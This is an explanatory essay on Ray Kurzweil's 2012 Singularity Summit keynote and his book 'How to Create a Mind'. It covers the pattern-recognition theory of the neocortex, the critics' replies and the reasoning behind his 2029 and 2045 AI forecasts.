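# Ray Kurzweil's "How to Create a Mind" keynote at the 2012 Singularity Summit

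## The talk, the conference and the ideas it assumed

The American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil gave the talk "How to Create a Mind" on 13 October 2012 as the keynote of the Singularity Summit, a two-day conference in San Francisco. His book of the same name came out a month later. Both rest on two claims that Kurzweil had been making for years: that information technology improves exponentially, and that engineers can work out how the human brain thinks and use what they learn to build intelligent machines. He had also predicted that computers would be as intelligent as people by 2029.

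### Kurzweil and the Summit

Kurzweil was 64 and had spent much of his career on pattern recognition, which means getting a machine to sort messy input, such as printed letters or continuous speech, into the right categories. According to the author's note on Penguin Random House's page for *How to Create a Mind*, he was the principal inventor of the first omni-font optical character recognition (software that reads print in any ordinary typeface), a machine that reads print aloud to blind people, and the first large-vocabulary speech recognition software on the market. Perhaps unsurprisingly, his theory of the brain is also based on pattern recognizers.

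By 2012 the general public knew Kurzweil better as a forecaster. The date of 2029 comes from two of his earlier books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), according to the biographical note in his later sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*. *The Singularity Is Near* was a bestseller and the source of the keynote's opening joke.

The Singularity Institute, the non-profit behind the Summit, was much less optimistic than Kurzweil. Since its founding in 2000 it had argued that self-improving AI could displace human civilization, perhaps without any hostile intent, by using up the resources people need to live. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) restates that argument. Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and the institute founded the conference in 2006, according to *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), a page of short descriptions of the year's talks. The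 first one took place at Stanford University. For 2012 the organisers hired the Nob Hill Masonic Center and expected more than 800 people, according to their announcement in RoboticsTomorrow, *Singularity Summit 2012 Registration Now Open* (2012). Hamdan Azhar, a data scientist who reported from the hall in Mic's *Human Immortality*, put the attendance at several hundred, most commonly white men between 20 and 40 with some technical background.

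The programme was broader than the summit's name suggests. Temple Grandin, the animal scientist and autism advocate, spoke about how different people think, and Linda Avey, a co-founder of the genetic testing company 23andMe, spoke about personal genomics. The speakers on AI did not share one view. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, warned that people who predict what machines can never do end up being proved wrong. Azhar reported that he also conceded that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any kind of intellectual work) was unlikely to suit humanity's goals, which was why the institute wanted new mathematics for making it safe. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, proposed reserving the word "singularity" for the day a machine crosses "the barrier of meaning". Robin Hanson, an economist, speculated about class systems among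 artificial minds. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, demonstrated a system that sorted images from YouTube videos into kinds of object without direction from its programmers. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong (2012) begged the audience to be less certain about when AI would arrive.

The 2012 Summit turned out to be the institute's last, although nobody seems to have billed it that way. The annual event had brought together people who looked forward to superhuman AI and people who feared it. In its December newsletter, the Singularity Institute told supporters that Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation Kurzweil had co-founded, had acquired the conference. The institute presented the sale as part of a shift from building a movement to doing research. It set most of the proceeds aside for a team working on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably serves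 human interests, and expected to co-produce the Summit in some later years. It also agreed to change its name, to reduce confusion between the two brands, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The archive on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page stops at 2012.

### The ideas behind the talk

Kurzweil was addressing an audience that knew his vocabulary. Four terms need explaining to anyone else.

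The first is the singularity itself. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who also spoke at the 2012 Summit, popularised the idea in a 1993 essay. In notes for a later talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he described it as the point at which technology lets people create, or become, creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect. In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2010 he stood by those dates. The word suggests a black hole, from which no light escapes, because people living before the singularity cannot see what comes after it. Kurzweil uses the word a little differently, to mean a period of very rapid change. He dates this to 2045, sixteen years after he expects machines to reach the human level, and readers often confuse the two dates.

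The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's account of why any of this should happen soon. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so progress accelerates. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), Kurzweil said that stone tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years to spread, the printing press two centuries, and the telephone half a century, while search engines and social networks became commonplace within a few years. He sees Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as one episode in a longer trend.

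A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. Over thirty years, it grows by a factor of about a billion if it doubles every year, but only about 33,000 if it doubles every two years. A forecast based on such growth therefore depends heavily on the doubling time and on whether the doubling continues. Kurzweil's "law" is a generalisation from past trends, and nothing in physics guarantees that it will hold.

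Kurzweil's usual criterion for human-level AI is a demanding version of the Turing test. In the test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot do so reliably. Kurzweil uses this criterion because the judge may raise any subject.

The last concept is the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain. In *How to Make a Mind*, an extract from the book, Kurzweil (2013) writes that only mammals can think hierarchically. They can represent a structure of several parts with a symbol and use that symbol as part of a larger structure, as letters make up words and words make up sentences. He places this ability in the neocortex, which in his theory consists of about 300 million small pattern recognizers. In a January 2013 interview, Fortune's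 *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he attributed language, art and science to the extra neocortex that came with *Homo sapiens*.

### What Kurzweil said

Kurzweil spoke on Saturday afternoon, right after the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, and talked without a script for more than an hour. Azhar's report for Mic is the best contemporary account of the talk. *Reporting on the 2012 Singularity Summit* (2012), a post on the life extension site Fight Aging!, reprinted part of it in October, the same month as the talk and before any videos of the summit had appeared.

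"The singularity is near," Kurzweil began, quietly and with a grin. "No, it isn't here yet," he added, "but it's getting nearer." The audience laughed and applauded. He then presented statistics and time-series graphs, mixed with personal anecdotes. He argued that computing power and innovation had grown exponentially over recent decades, that life expectancy and income had risen alongside them, and that all progress stems from the law of accelerating returns.

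Kurzweil then turned to his current project, reverse-engineering the human brain. He singled out intelligence among technologies because he saw it as the source of the others, including genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He argued that mastering artificial intelligence would therefore open frontiers that people cannot yet imagine. This argument links the two halves of the talk, since the brain is supposed to show how to use the hardware that the growth curves are supposed to predict.

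Azhar arranged the rest by theme, so it is uncertain when in the hour Kurzweil made these points. Kurzweil said that people tend to think the world is getting worse and to blame technology for it, and he disputed both beliefs. He called the moment "the quiet before the storm for 3D printing" and predicted that physical goods would soon become an information technology, which would bring more abundance and less fighting over resources. He also rejected the division between humans and machines, saying the two would fuse into a "human-machine civilization". *Singularity Summit 2012* describes the keynote with the same emphasis, mentioning the worldwide rise in health and wealth since 1800 and Kurzweil's speculation that combining human with artificial intelligence would keep the rise going.

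Neither account of "How to Create a Mind" contains much about minds. Azhar gives the brain project a sentence or two, and the description doesn't mention the neocortex. The 300 million recognizers and their hierarchy come from the book and from interviews of the same months, such as *Ray Kurzweil on How To Create A Mind* (2012), which Singularity Weblog posted on the day of the keynote. The mechanics of fusing with machines also come from outside the two accounts. Kurzweil told Fortune that in the 2030s, devices the size of blood cells would link the neocortex to computers in the cloud. Neither account mentions 2029. Kurzweil held to that date before and after the Summit, but it is unconfirmed whether he gave it in the talk.

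Regular visitors to the Summit would have recognised most of the material in the 2012 keynote, which combined two of Kurzweil's earlier subjects, exponential growth and the brain. MIRI's archive lists a Kurzweil talk on exponential progress in information technologies in 2008 and another on the predictability of that growth in 2009. His 2010 talk was called "The mind and how to build one", close to the title of his later book. In 2011 he spoke on "From Eliza to Watson to passing the Turing Test". Eliza was a simple chatbot of the 1960s, and Watson was the IBM system that had just beaten the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

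Other Summit speakers had also looked to the brain for a design. At the 2010 Summit, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed combining systems neuroscience with machine learning, and the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski argued that reverse-engineering brains was within reach.

### How the hall received it

Azhar noticed an "aura of exuberance" among the audience, and wondered at times whether it was almost irrational. He was most affected by an exchange after the talk, when a man stood up, told Kurzweil that he was in his sixties too, and asked in a faltering voice, "Do you think we'll make it?" Azhar took a few seconds to realise that they were talking about living forever.

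Kurzweil replied without hesitation that life expectancy tables reflect the past, and that within 25 years medicine would be adding a year of life for every year that passed. "We have a very good chance of making it through," he said. Advocates of life extension call this threshold longevity escape velocity, the point at which a person's remaining life expectancy stops shrinking with age. Kurzweil was right about the tables. The standard ones apply current death rates to people who will be old in the future, so they understate how long people will live if medicine keeps improving. But he did not address the chance of dying before the threshold is reached. He would be 89 in 2037, at the end of those 25 years, and the tables of the time gave an American man of his age much less than an even chance of living that long. Even then, escape velocity would describe an average and would not guarantee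 any one person's survival.

In his lecture, Pinker had just presented evidence that violence has declined over the long run: archaeological findings on violent death in prehistoric societies, falling homicide rates in Europe over the past thousand years, and the absence of wars between major powers since 1945. Kurzweil cited this as further evidence for his own thesis that health, wealth and happiness grow exponentially. Pinker did not make that claim or mention the singularity in the lecture, and Azhar noted that in 2008 Pinker had seen "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity".

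The two men also explained the decline differently. Pinker credited culture, modernity and the institutions of the Enlightenment. Their explanations may overlap, because Pinker linked part of the decline to widespread literacy, and print is an information technology. He argued that reading fiction and history teaches people to see things from other perspectives. If he is right, technology helped make people gentler, but that would not show that gentleness grows exponentially. Improvement measured by homicide rates also has a limit, since they cannot fall below zero.

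Azhar's own objection went further. He questioned how anyone could know that health, wealth and happiness would keep rising after the singularity if it is, by definition, a break that drastically alters the course of history. He suggested that the honest answer would be "I don't know". At the party that evening, he asked Kurzweil whether the trends would continue. Kurzweil grinned, paused, and said, "They will." When Azhar asked whether that was a prediction, Kurzweil said yes.

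This reply is weak because it repeats the forecast without giving a reason for it. Kurzweil could have given a better one by pointing out that Azhar was assuming a sudden event, close to Vinge's picture of a horizon that nobody can see past, whereas Kurzweil's singularity is a steep stretch of a curve that is already under way. Extending a curve through its steep part may be rash, but it is not self-contradictory. This defence would still not show whether the results will be good, because the law of accelerating returns is a claim about what technology can do, and more capable technology does not necessarily make people healthier or happier. Muehlhauser had made much the same point on the same stage that day, when he said that advanced AI was unlikely to serve human goals by default.

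The next item in the archive after Kurzweil's talk is a question-and-answer session with Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on human judgement. Asked which biases affect thinking about the singularity, Kahneman named the tendency to believe in scenarios because they seem inevitable, according to *Singularity Summit 2012*. Vinge, by contrast, told Azhar that the singularity will happen whatever anyone does or thinks, and compared it to an avalanche.

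### The book and the move to Google

Viking published the 336-page *How to Create a Mind* on 13 November 2012, a month after the keynote. The *Book Summary* on the book's website presents it as the next step after *The Singularity Is Near*, which is to find out precisely how the brain works and then apply that knowledge to build "vastly intelligent machines". In December Kurzweil joined Google, where Norvig already worked, as a director of engineering, which gave him the chance to try this. CRN's *Need More Brainpower?*, a trade-press report on a later keynote, also mentions the position. In that keynote Kurzweil still described his own neocortex as 300 million modules and still hoped to add more from the cloud.

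## How Kurzweil said the neocortex works, and what critics replied

According to Kurzweil's pattern recognition theory of mind, the whole neocortex consists of copies of one small circuit, each with about 100 neurons that learn one pattern. In a December 2012 radio interview, transcribed in KCUR's *Is It Possible To Create A Mind?* (2012), Kurzweil said that the recognizers for irony and humour are the same as those for the crossbar in a capital A, but higher in the hierarchy. He knew that many neuroscientists disagreed, and told Fortune that much of the field assumes that different regions run different algorithms.

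### Inside a pattern recognizer

Wadhawan (2014) reproduces the book's summary of how one recognizer works. Its inputs arrive through dendrites, the fibres that bring signals into a neuron. Each input comes from a lower-level recognizer, which fires when it finds a simpler pattern. The inputs form an ordered list, even when the pattern is two-dimensional, such as a face. Kurzweil thinks this is why people struggle to recite the alphabet backwards.

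For each input, the recognizer stores three numbers: the input's importance to the pattern, its expected size (in speech, this might be the length of a vowel), and how much that size usually varies. It uses these numbers and the incoming signals to compute the probability that its pattern is present. If the probability passes a threshold, the recognizer fires and sends a signal to every higher-level recognizer that uses the pattern. It can fire with some inputs missing, so people can recognise a partly hidden face.

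Signals also travel downwards. Once a recognizer has received most of its inputs, it signals the lower recognizers responsible for the rest. This lowers their thresholds, so they fire on weaker evidence. Inhibitory signals, which make a recognizer less likely to fire, come from below when the parts do not fit the pattern and from above when the context makes the pattern implausible.

A newborn has the recognizers and a large stock of unused connections, but no hierarchy. When the neocortex encounters a pattern it does not recognise, it stores the pattern and links it to the simpler ones that form it. Kurzweil told the radio programme that children build the hierarchy one level at a time, starting with many spare copies of common patterns, perhaps thousands for the crossbar alone. By age 20 they have used all 300 million recognizers, and from then on they have to give up some spare copies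 to learn anything new.

### Reading the word APPLE

At the bottom of the hierarchy, recognizers fire for two slanted strokes and a crossbar, and their signals make a recognizer for the letter A fire. Other recognizers detect P, P, L and E in the same way, and the five letters in order make the recognizer for APPLE fire. At higher levels, the written word, the sound of someone saying it and the smell of the fruit can all contribute to the idea of an apple.

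Fourmilab's review of the book gives the example of reading APPLE when the last letter is smudged, but warns against taking it as a literal account of the brain. The first four letters bring the APPLE recognizer close to its threshold, and it sends a signal down that lowers the threshold for E. The faint marks in the smudge are then enough to make the E recognizer fire, which completes the word.

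The letters APPL also begin APPLY, so the recognizers for Y receive a similar signal. An example with invented numbers shows how the evidence should combine. Suppose the marks in the smudge would appear with probability 0.2 if the letter were E, 0.2 if it were F and 0.1 if it were Y. The marks alone cannot distinguish E from F. But if the first four letters make E 70% likely, Y 30% likely and F practically impossible, then E scores 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and Y scores 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the probability of E is 0.14 / 0.17, or about 82%. Lowering a threshold roughly approximates this calculation. It also explains why a reader who strongly expects a letter may see it when it isn't there.

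In 1981 the psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart had already published a model much like this, in which strokes activate letters, letters activate words, and words send activation back down to their letters. They used it to explain why people identify a letter more easily inside a word than on its own. The example therefore supports hierarchy and feedback in reading, which few people disputed, but Kurzweil also makes the bolder claim that the same circuit does everything else.

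### The neuron count

Kurzweil's 300 million recognizers, at 100 neurons each, would need 30 billion neurons, but the human cerebral cortex has about 16 billion. Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues got that figure in 2009 by dissolving brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei that came from neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, puts it at 19% of the brain's 86 billion neurons and lists three other studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Individuals vary a great deal, and the highest count in those three studies was 32 billion, so a few people might have enough neurons for Kurzweil's figure. In 2025, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues still gave 16 billion as the human average in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*.

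Nobody had counted the recognizers, so Kurzweil estimated their number from cortical columns, vertical structures about half a millimetre wide that each contain some 60,000 neurons, according to Shortform's summary of the book. At 100 neurons per recognizer, a column holds 600 recognizers, and half a million columns hold 300 million. Dividing 16 billion neurons by 100 instead gives 160 million recognizers, or fewer if some neurons do other work. An error of less than a factor of two matters little to a theory of how the neocortex works. But the figure of 300 million, which Kurzweil repeated in one interview after another, sounds like a measurement rather than a rough estimate.

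### The engineering version

Kurzweil acknowledged that the recognizer resembles speech recognition software. In a Q&A on the website for his book How to Create a Mind, he wrote that the mathematics of the neocortex is very similar to hierarchical hidden Markov models, a method he had helped pioneer a couple of decades earlier.

A hidden Markov model infers a sequence of states that nobody can observe from signals that anyone can measure. In speech, the states are the sounds that the speaker intended, and the signals are measurements of the audio in short slices of time. The model contains the probability that each state follows another, and the probability that each state produces a given signal. For states s₁, s₂, … and signals o₁, o₂, …, it assigns the combined probability

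P = p(s₁) · p(o₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁) · p(o₂|s₂) · p(s₃|s₂) · p(o₃|s₃) · …

and the software searches for the states that make P largest. A state can follow itself, which is how the model represents size. If a vowel repeats from one slice to the next with probability 0.9, it lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 slices on average. In the hierarchical version, each state can contain a smaller model of the same kind, so a word contains syllables and a syllable contains sounds.

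Training on recorded speech can supply the probabilities, but an engineer still has to choose the number of levels, the thresholds and many other settings. Kurzweil used genetic algorithms to choose them. Such an algorithm creates many random combinations of settings, tests each one, combines the best performers into a new generation, and repeats. He proposed tuning an artificial neocortex the same way.

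In the published extract from the book, Kurzweil suggests starting with networks that have already learned to recognise speech, print and the structure of language. The system would then read the same documents repeatedly, learning roughly one new conceptual level each time. He would add a module that scans all the system's ideas for contradictions, which he thinks human brains lack, and another that searches unrelated fields for answers to open questions. The designers would also have to give the system a goal.

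Kurzweil identified a serious gap in this plan himself. On the book's website, he explained that AI had not yet matched the brain's ability to build the hierarchy, because most hierarchical hidden Markov models have fairly fixed connections. Yet in his theory, building the hierarchy is the neocortex's central achievement. Existing software could therefore show that a finished hierarchy is useful for recognising speech, but could not show how a brain comes to have one. (Artificial neural networks, which Kurzweil rated less highly in the book, later became the dominant approach.)

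Software's success with speech is also weak evidence about how the brain works. Joe Herbert, a Cambridge neuroscientist, wrote in a 2013 letter to The New York Review of Books that computers and brains may both recognise patterns but "they do it differently".

### Is the neocortex uniform?

The idea that the neocortex is uniform is much older than Kurzweil's book. According to Shortform, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noticed in the 1950s that the neocortex has a similar layout whether it handles vision, language or abstract reasoning. In 1978 he proposed that it performs the same basic operation everywhere. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, based a theory of intelligence on this idea in *On Intelligence* (2004). He and Dileep George, an AI researcher, then developed the theory into software called hierarchical temporal memory, which learns sequences at several levels and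 predicts what comes next. Kurzweil acknowledged that his model resembled theirs but thought hidden Markov models were better at detecting patterns. George wrote one of the endorsements on the website for Kurzweil's book.

Kurzweil's newer evidence for the recognizer itself came from *A synaptic organizing principle for cortical neuronal groups* (2011), by Rodrigo Perin, Thomas Berger and Henry Markram. They recorded from up to a dozen neurons at a time in slices of rat cortex, and found that two neurons were more likely to connect if they shared many neighbours. This pattern implies clusters of a few dozen cells. They suggested that the clusters might be innate building blocks that learning combines into larger structures, which is close to Kurzweil's idea of a module. But the slices received no sensory input, so the experiment could not show that a cluster recognises any pattern, let alone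 exactly one. It also covered only one type of neuron in one region.

He cited Van Wedeen and colleagues on the wiring between recognizers. They used a form of MRI that traces nerve fibres by the movement of water along them. *The Geometric Structure of the Brain Fiber Pathways* (2012) reported that fibres in human and monkey brains cross nearly at right angles, like the threads of a cloth. Kurzweil saw this as a ready-made grid through which recognizers could connect. Marco Catani and colleagues challenged the finding in the same journal that year. They argued that the grid was probably an artefact, because the method has difficulty separating fibres that cross at narrower angles, and that a different analysis showed crossings at many angles. Wedeen's team defended its result. Even if the team was right, the finding adds little support to Kurzweil's case, since a regular grid could serve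 many different algorithms.

The visual cortex of blind people is better evidence. Kurzweil told his radio audience that in people blind from birth, V1, the region that normally detects edges, takes on high-level concepts in language. Several experiments support him. Marina Bedny and colleagues (2011) found that the visual cortex of people born blind responds to spoken language, and more strongly to sentences than to lists of unrelated words. Amir Amedi and colleagues had already shown in 2004 that disrupting the area with magnetic pulses led blind volunteers to make more mistakes when they had to think of verbs. This suggests that the region contributes to language processing rather than merely being active during it.

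Neuroscientists disagree about how much a cortical region's function can change. In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed the classic cases, including blindness, and argued that regions do not acquire wholly new functions. They think losing one input exposes or strengthens abilities that a region already had. If they are right, V1 is much less interchangeable with the rest of the neocortex than Kurzweil thought.

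More recent work has found shared wiring rules, but these do not establish a shared algorithm. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium, a large American research collaboration, published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about half a billion connections, and recordings of many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used these data in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) and found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect, both within and between visual areas. Kurzweil would expect a rule like this. But the data come from the visual areas of one mouse, so they cannot show whether the regions for planning or language follow the same rule. Regions also differ anatomically. The motor cortex, for example, has hardly any of the cell layer that receives most of the input to V1.

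### The genome argument

Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and takes two bits to record, so the genome comes to about 800 million bytes. Because much of it is repetitive, Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to 50 million bytes. He attributed half of that to the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* gives these figures and then disputes them.

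In August 2010, the developmental biologist PZ Myers called the premise "utterly false" because the genome contains molecular tools and the rules for switching them on and off, not a design for the brain. The brain takes shape as cells interact during development, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions.

Kurzweil replied that he only wanted to set an upper limit on how much information the brain's design could contain before experience adds to it, and that he had never proposed to read the design from the genome. He had drawn this distinction before, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. There he estimated that describing the brain's connections would take a million times more information than the genome contains, and explained that the genome specifies processes that begin randomly and then organise themselves.

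This did not satisfy Myers. Counting the transistors in an Intel chip, Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered, tells nobody how much information went into the programs that run on it. He agreed that the neocortex repeats similar elements but objected that each neuron is "as unique as a snowflake", with differences that matter and that the genome does not specify. (In the reply that Myers was answering, Kurzweil had put the number of cortical modules at about a billion, more than three times his figure of 2012.)

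The chip analogy weakens Kurzweil's argument less than it seems to, because he planned to supply the equivalent of software separately, through education. But Myers was right that the calculation leaves something out. A short recipe for an object limits the object's complexity only if one also counts whatever carries out the recipe, which here is a living cell and all its chemistry. Even a correct limit would be little help to an engineer, because there are 2^200,000,000 possible files of 25 million bytes, and knowing that one of them describes a brain does not make it easier to find.

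### Marcus and McGinn

The psychologist Gary Marcus, of New York University, reviewed the book for The New Yorker in November 2012 under the title "Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind". He thought little about the theory was new apart from its name. It reminded him of the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and even more of Hawkins's work. Marcus wanted to see a working computer model and pointed out that many programs built on similar principles had performed poorly.

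The underlying complaint is about evidence. Almost any skill has parts, and the parts have parts, so a hierarchy of recognizers can describe nearly anything people do once they have done it. A useful theory would also predict something surprising, such as which errors people will make or which ideas they will find impossible to learn. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel went further in The Washington Post, objecting to the word "theory" because nobody could test Kurzweil's account. That goes too far, because Kurzweil made specific claims that experiments could refute: that modules have about 100 neurons, that every region uses identical algorithms, and that learning happens one level at a time. However, he did not report any tests of his own, and the studies he relied on were designed to answer other questions.

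Marcus also had a rival view of the mind as a kluge, a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work, which he discussed that December in an interview with Danaylov (2012), *Gary Marcus on AI*. Evolution modifies whatever is already there, so one would expect many specialised mechanisms rather than one elegant algorithm. Defenders of uniformity answer that the human neocortex expanded quickly in evolutionary terms, and that copying an existing circuit is the easiest way to get more cortex. Both arguments are plausible, but researchers still need to examine the circuits.

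The philosopher Colin McGinn made a more basic objection in The New York Review of Books in March 2013. He argued that recognition is part of perception. A person who sees an apple can recognise it, but someone who imagines an apple, decides to buy one or works out the price of six has nothing in front of them to recognise. McGinn listed emotion, reasoning, intention, pain and mood among the things the theory leaves unexplained.

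Kurzweil's answer is that the hierarchy also runs without input from the senses, as one pattern triggers another. This happens haphazardly in dreams and in a more orderly way when people solve problems, according to the summary in Wadhawan. But if "recognition" includes every case of one pattern triggering another, then the claim that thought is pattern recognition means little more than that thoughts lead to other thoughts. Kurzweil would still have to explain why they lead to the right ones, for instance when someone follows a proof.

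McGinn's other charge was that Kurzweil treats parts of the brain as little people who recognise and expect things, a mistake philosophers call the homunculus fallacy. *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy* (Piippo, 2013) quotes a passage in which McGinn finds the same mistake in neuroscience textbooks, wherever they describe the brain as processing information or sending signals. Herbert defended the textbooks in his letter, arguing that assemblies of neurons really do recognise things and that the brain generates the mind "as wings enable flight". McGinn replied that it is birds that fly, not their wings, and that neurons likewise enable people to think but do not think themselves.

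McGinn may well be right about the mental vocabulary, but this charge barely weakens the theory, because every step can be restated without it. A cluster of cells fires when certain other clusters have fired, and its output changes their thresholds. An engineer could build the result from either description. McGinn's objection about perception is much harder to answer by rewording the theory.

### Watson and the barrier of meaning

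Kurzweil's favourite example of a machine that handled language was Watson, IBM's *Jeopardy!* champion, which learned by reading 200 million pages of text. Hundreds of subsystems proposed and scored possible answers, and Kurzweil put Watson's accuracy on the show's questions at about 80%. Critics said Watson only used statistical probabilities and did not truly understand anything. Kurzweil answered on the book's website that people also resolve ambiguity by weighing the likelihood of different interpretations. He argued that if statistics rule out understanding, "the human brain has no true understanding either".

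The day after Kurzweil's keynote, Melanie Mitchell gave a talk at the Summit called "AI and the Barrier of Meaning". The phrase came from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever crash through that barrier. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020), Mitchell later defined the barrier as the belief that people actually understand the situations they encounter, while machines lack a humanlike grasp of the concepts involved. In her Summit talk, she argued that analogy is the key to human intelligence. According to *Finding the gorilla* (2012), her examples included Darwin comparing evolutionary competition to economic competition and John von Neumann comparing the brain to a computer.

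Kurzweil agreed that analogy was important. He considered all knowledge in the neocortex metaphorical, because it consists of patterns made of other patterns, and he wanted his artificial brain to search for parallels between distant fields. He and Mitchell differed over how much machines had already achieved. His argument about statistics refutes the claim that a statistical system could never understand anything, but it does not show that Watson understood anything, since two systems can both weigh probabilities and still represent very different things.

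Mitchell's barrier is hard to use as a test because "actually understand" does not specify what a machine would have to do. Kurzweil gave a more concrete standard. He wrote that a modified Watson could list the main themes of *A Tale of Two Cities* if it found documents that discussed them, but could not work them out from the novel alone.

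## Why Kurzweil said 2029, and how sound the reasoning was

In January 2013, Fortune asked Kurzweil how long it would be before anyone could build a functioning artificial brain. "On that question I've consistently said 2029," he answered. Writing *How to Create a Mind* had not changed the date, which he had kept since 1999. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes one of his "key (and consistent) predictions", that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, as an example of a forecast clear enough to check without rewording.

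### What the date refers to

The narrowest version of the claim is that a machine will pass the Turing test, and Kurzweil had a public bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. A broader version is that machines will match human intelligence in general. Kurzweil linked the two in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he wrote that passing the test would indicate intelligence indistinguishable from a person's. He told Fortune that computers were already better than people at logic, and that the cutting edge of human intelligence was "being funny, being sexy, expressing love in a convincing way".

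Kurzweil treated these as one prediction, because a judge who may raise any subject can ask for a joke or a letter of condolence as easily as a proof. But a machine could fulfill one without another. It might fool judges for an hour and still be unable to run a research project for a year, or do excellent research but fail the test because it answers too quickly and knows too much. Fortune's phrase, "a functioning artificial brain", suggests a machine that works the way a brain does, which none of Kurzweil's versions strictly requires.

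Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity comes from a separate calculation. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs it from his book. Kurzweil expected that by the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend about $10^12 a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then perform 10^26 calculations per second, which is also his estimate for all living human brains combined. He did not think this would change human life profoundly enough to count as the singularity. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, and each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all those brains.

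AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be a billion, and it does look arbitrary. The calculation also requires growth to speed up. Getting from 10^17 to 10^26 in about 13 years takes 30 doublings, or one about every five months. Kurzweil did expect the growth rate to rise, but relying on that makes 2045 a less secure prediction than 2029.

### The hardware

The argument for 2029 has three steps:

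1. A human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second.
2. The price of computation halves about every year, so anyone can work out when a machine of that capacity will be affordable.
3. Software and brain science also advance exponentially, so the programs will be ready at roughly the same time.

Kurzweil based the first step on estimates such as one by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec reckoned that a computer would need about 10^9 instructions per second to do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier, which gives a little under 10^14 for the whole brain. Kurzweil raised the figure to 10^16 to be on the safe side. For copying a particular person's mind in detail, he used 10^19.

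These numbers are soft. Vinge (2012), in *Who’s Afraid of First Movers?*, told the Summit that the Moore's law estimate and the estimate of the brain's capacity were both "highly dubious". But an error in the brain estimate matters much less than one might think. If the true requirement is k times larger than the estimate, and price-performance doubles every T years, the hardware arrives later by

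delay = T × log₂(k).

With yearly doubling, a hundredfold error costs 6.6 years. Even a thousandfold error, which is the difference between 10^16 and 10^19, costs only ten.

In 2005 Kurzweil said that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year. But in *The Singularity is Nearer*, he reports that a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in roughly 18 years, or one every 16 months, whereas yearly doubling would have produced a factor of about 260,000. At the slower pace, a hundredfold error shifts the date by nearly nine years instead of 6.6, which is still tolerable for a forecast made decades ahead.

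Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, proposed testing whether the trend would continue by asking if the supposed law would still have held had history gone a little differently. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns does badly on this test when he applies it to the evolution of life and to all of technology, because a few more meteor strikes could have delayed complex life by millions of years, and the ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution. The exponential growth of computing does much better. It has continued through several changes of underlying technology, and it is hard to think of a plausible history in which industrial civilisation lasted through the past fifty years without it.

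So the hardware half of the argument was respectable. Kurzweil had predicted that supercomputers would reach the brain's capacity by 2010 and personal computers by 2020. By one measure, a supercomputer had already done so before his talk. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 calculations per second in November 2011, about a year later than he predicted, but that speed did not make it intelligent.

### The software

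Kurzweil expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a machine to pass the Turing test a few years after that. On his own schedule, the 2029 date therefore depends mainly on the third step, not on hardware.

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected the missing software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. His evidence was that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, databases of brain scans were growing at about the same pace, and researchers quickly turned new data into working models. AI Impacts points out that he never compared this progress with hardware progress or measured it in years. It is therefore unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

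Understanding also need not grow as fast as data. Suppose that each new level of the brain's organisation takes ten times as much data to understand as the one before. If the data double every year, researchers master a new level every 3.3 years, so understanding grows linearly while the data grow exponentially. Three more levels would take ten years, and thirty would take a century. In 2012 nobody knew how many levels there were, or whether counting levels was the right way to measure progress.

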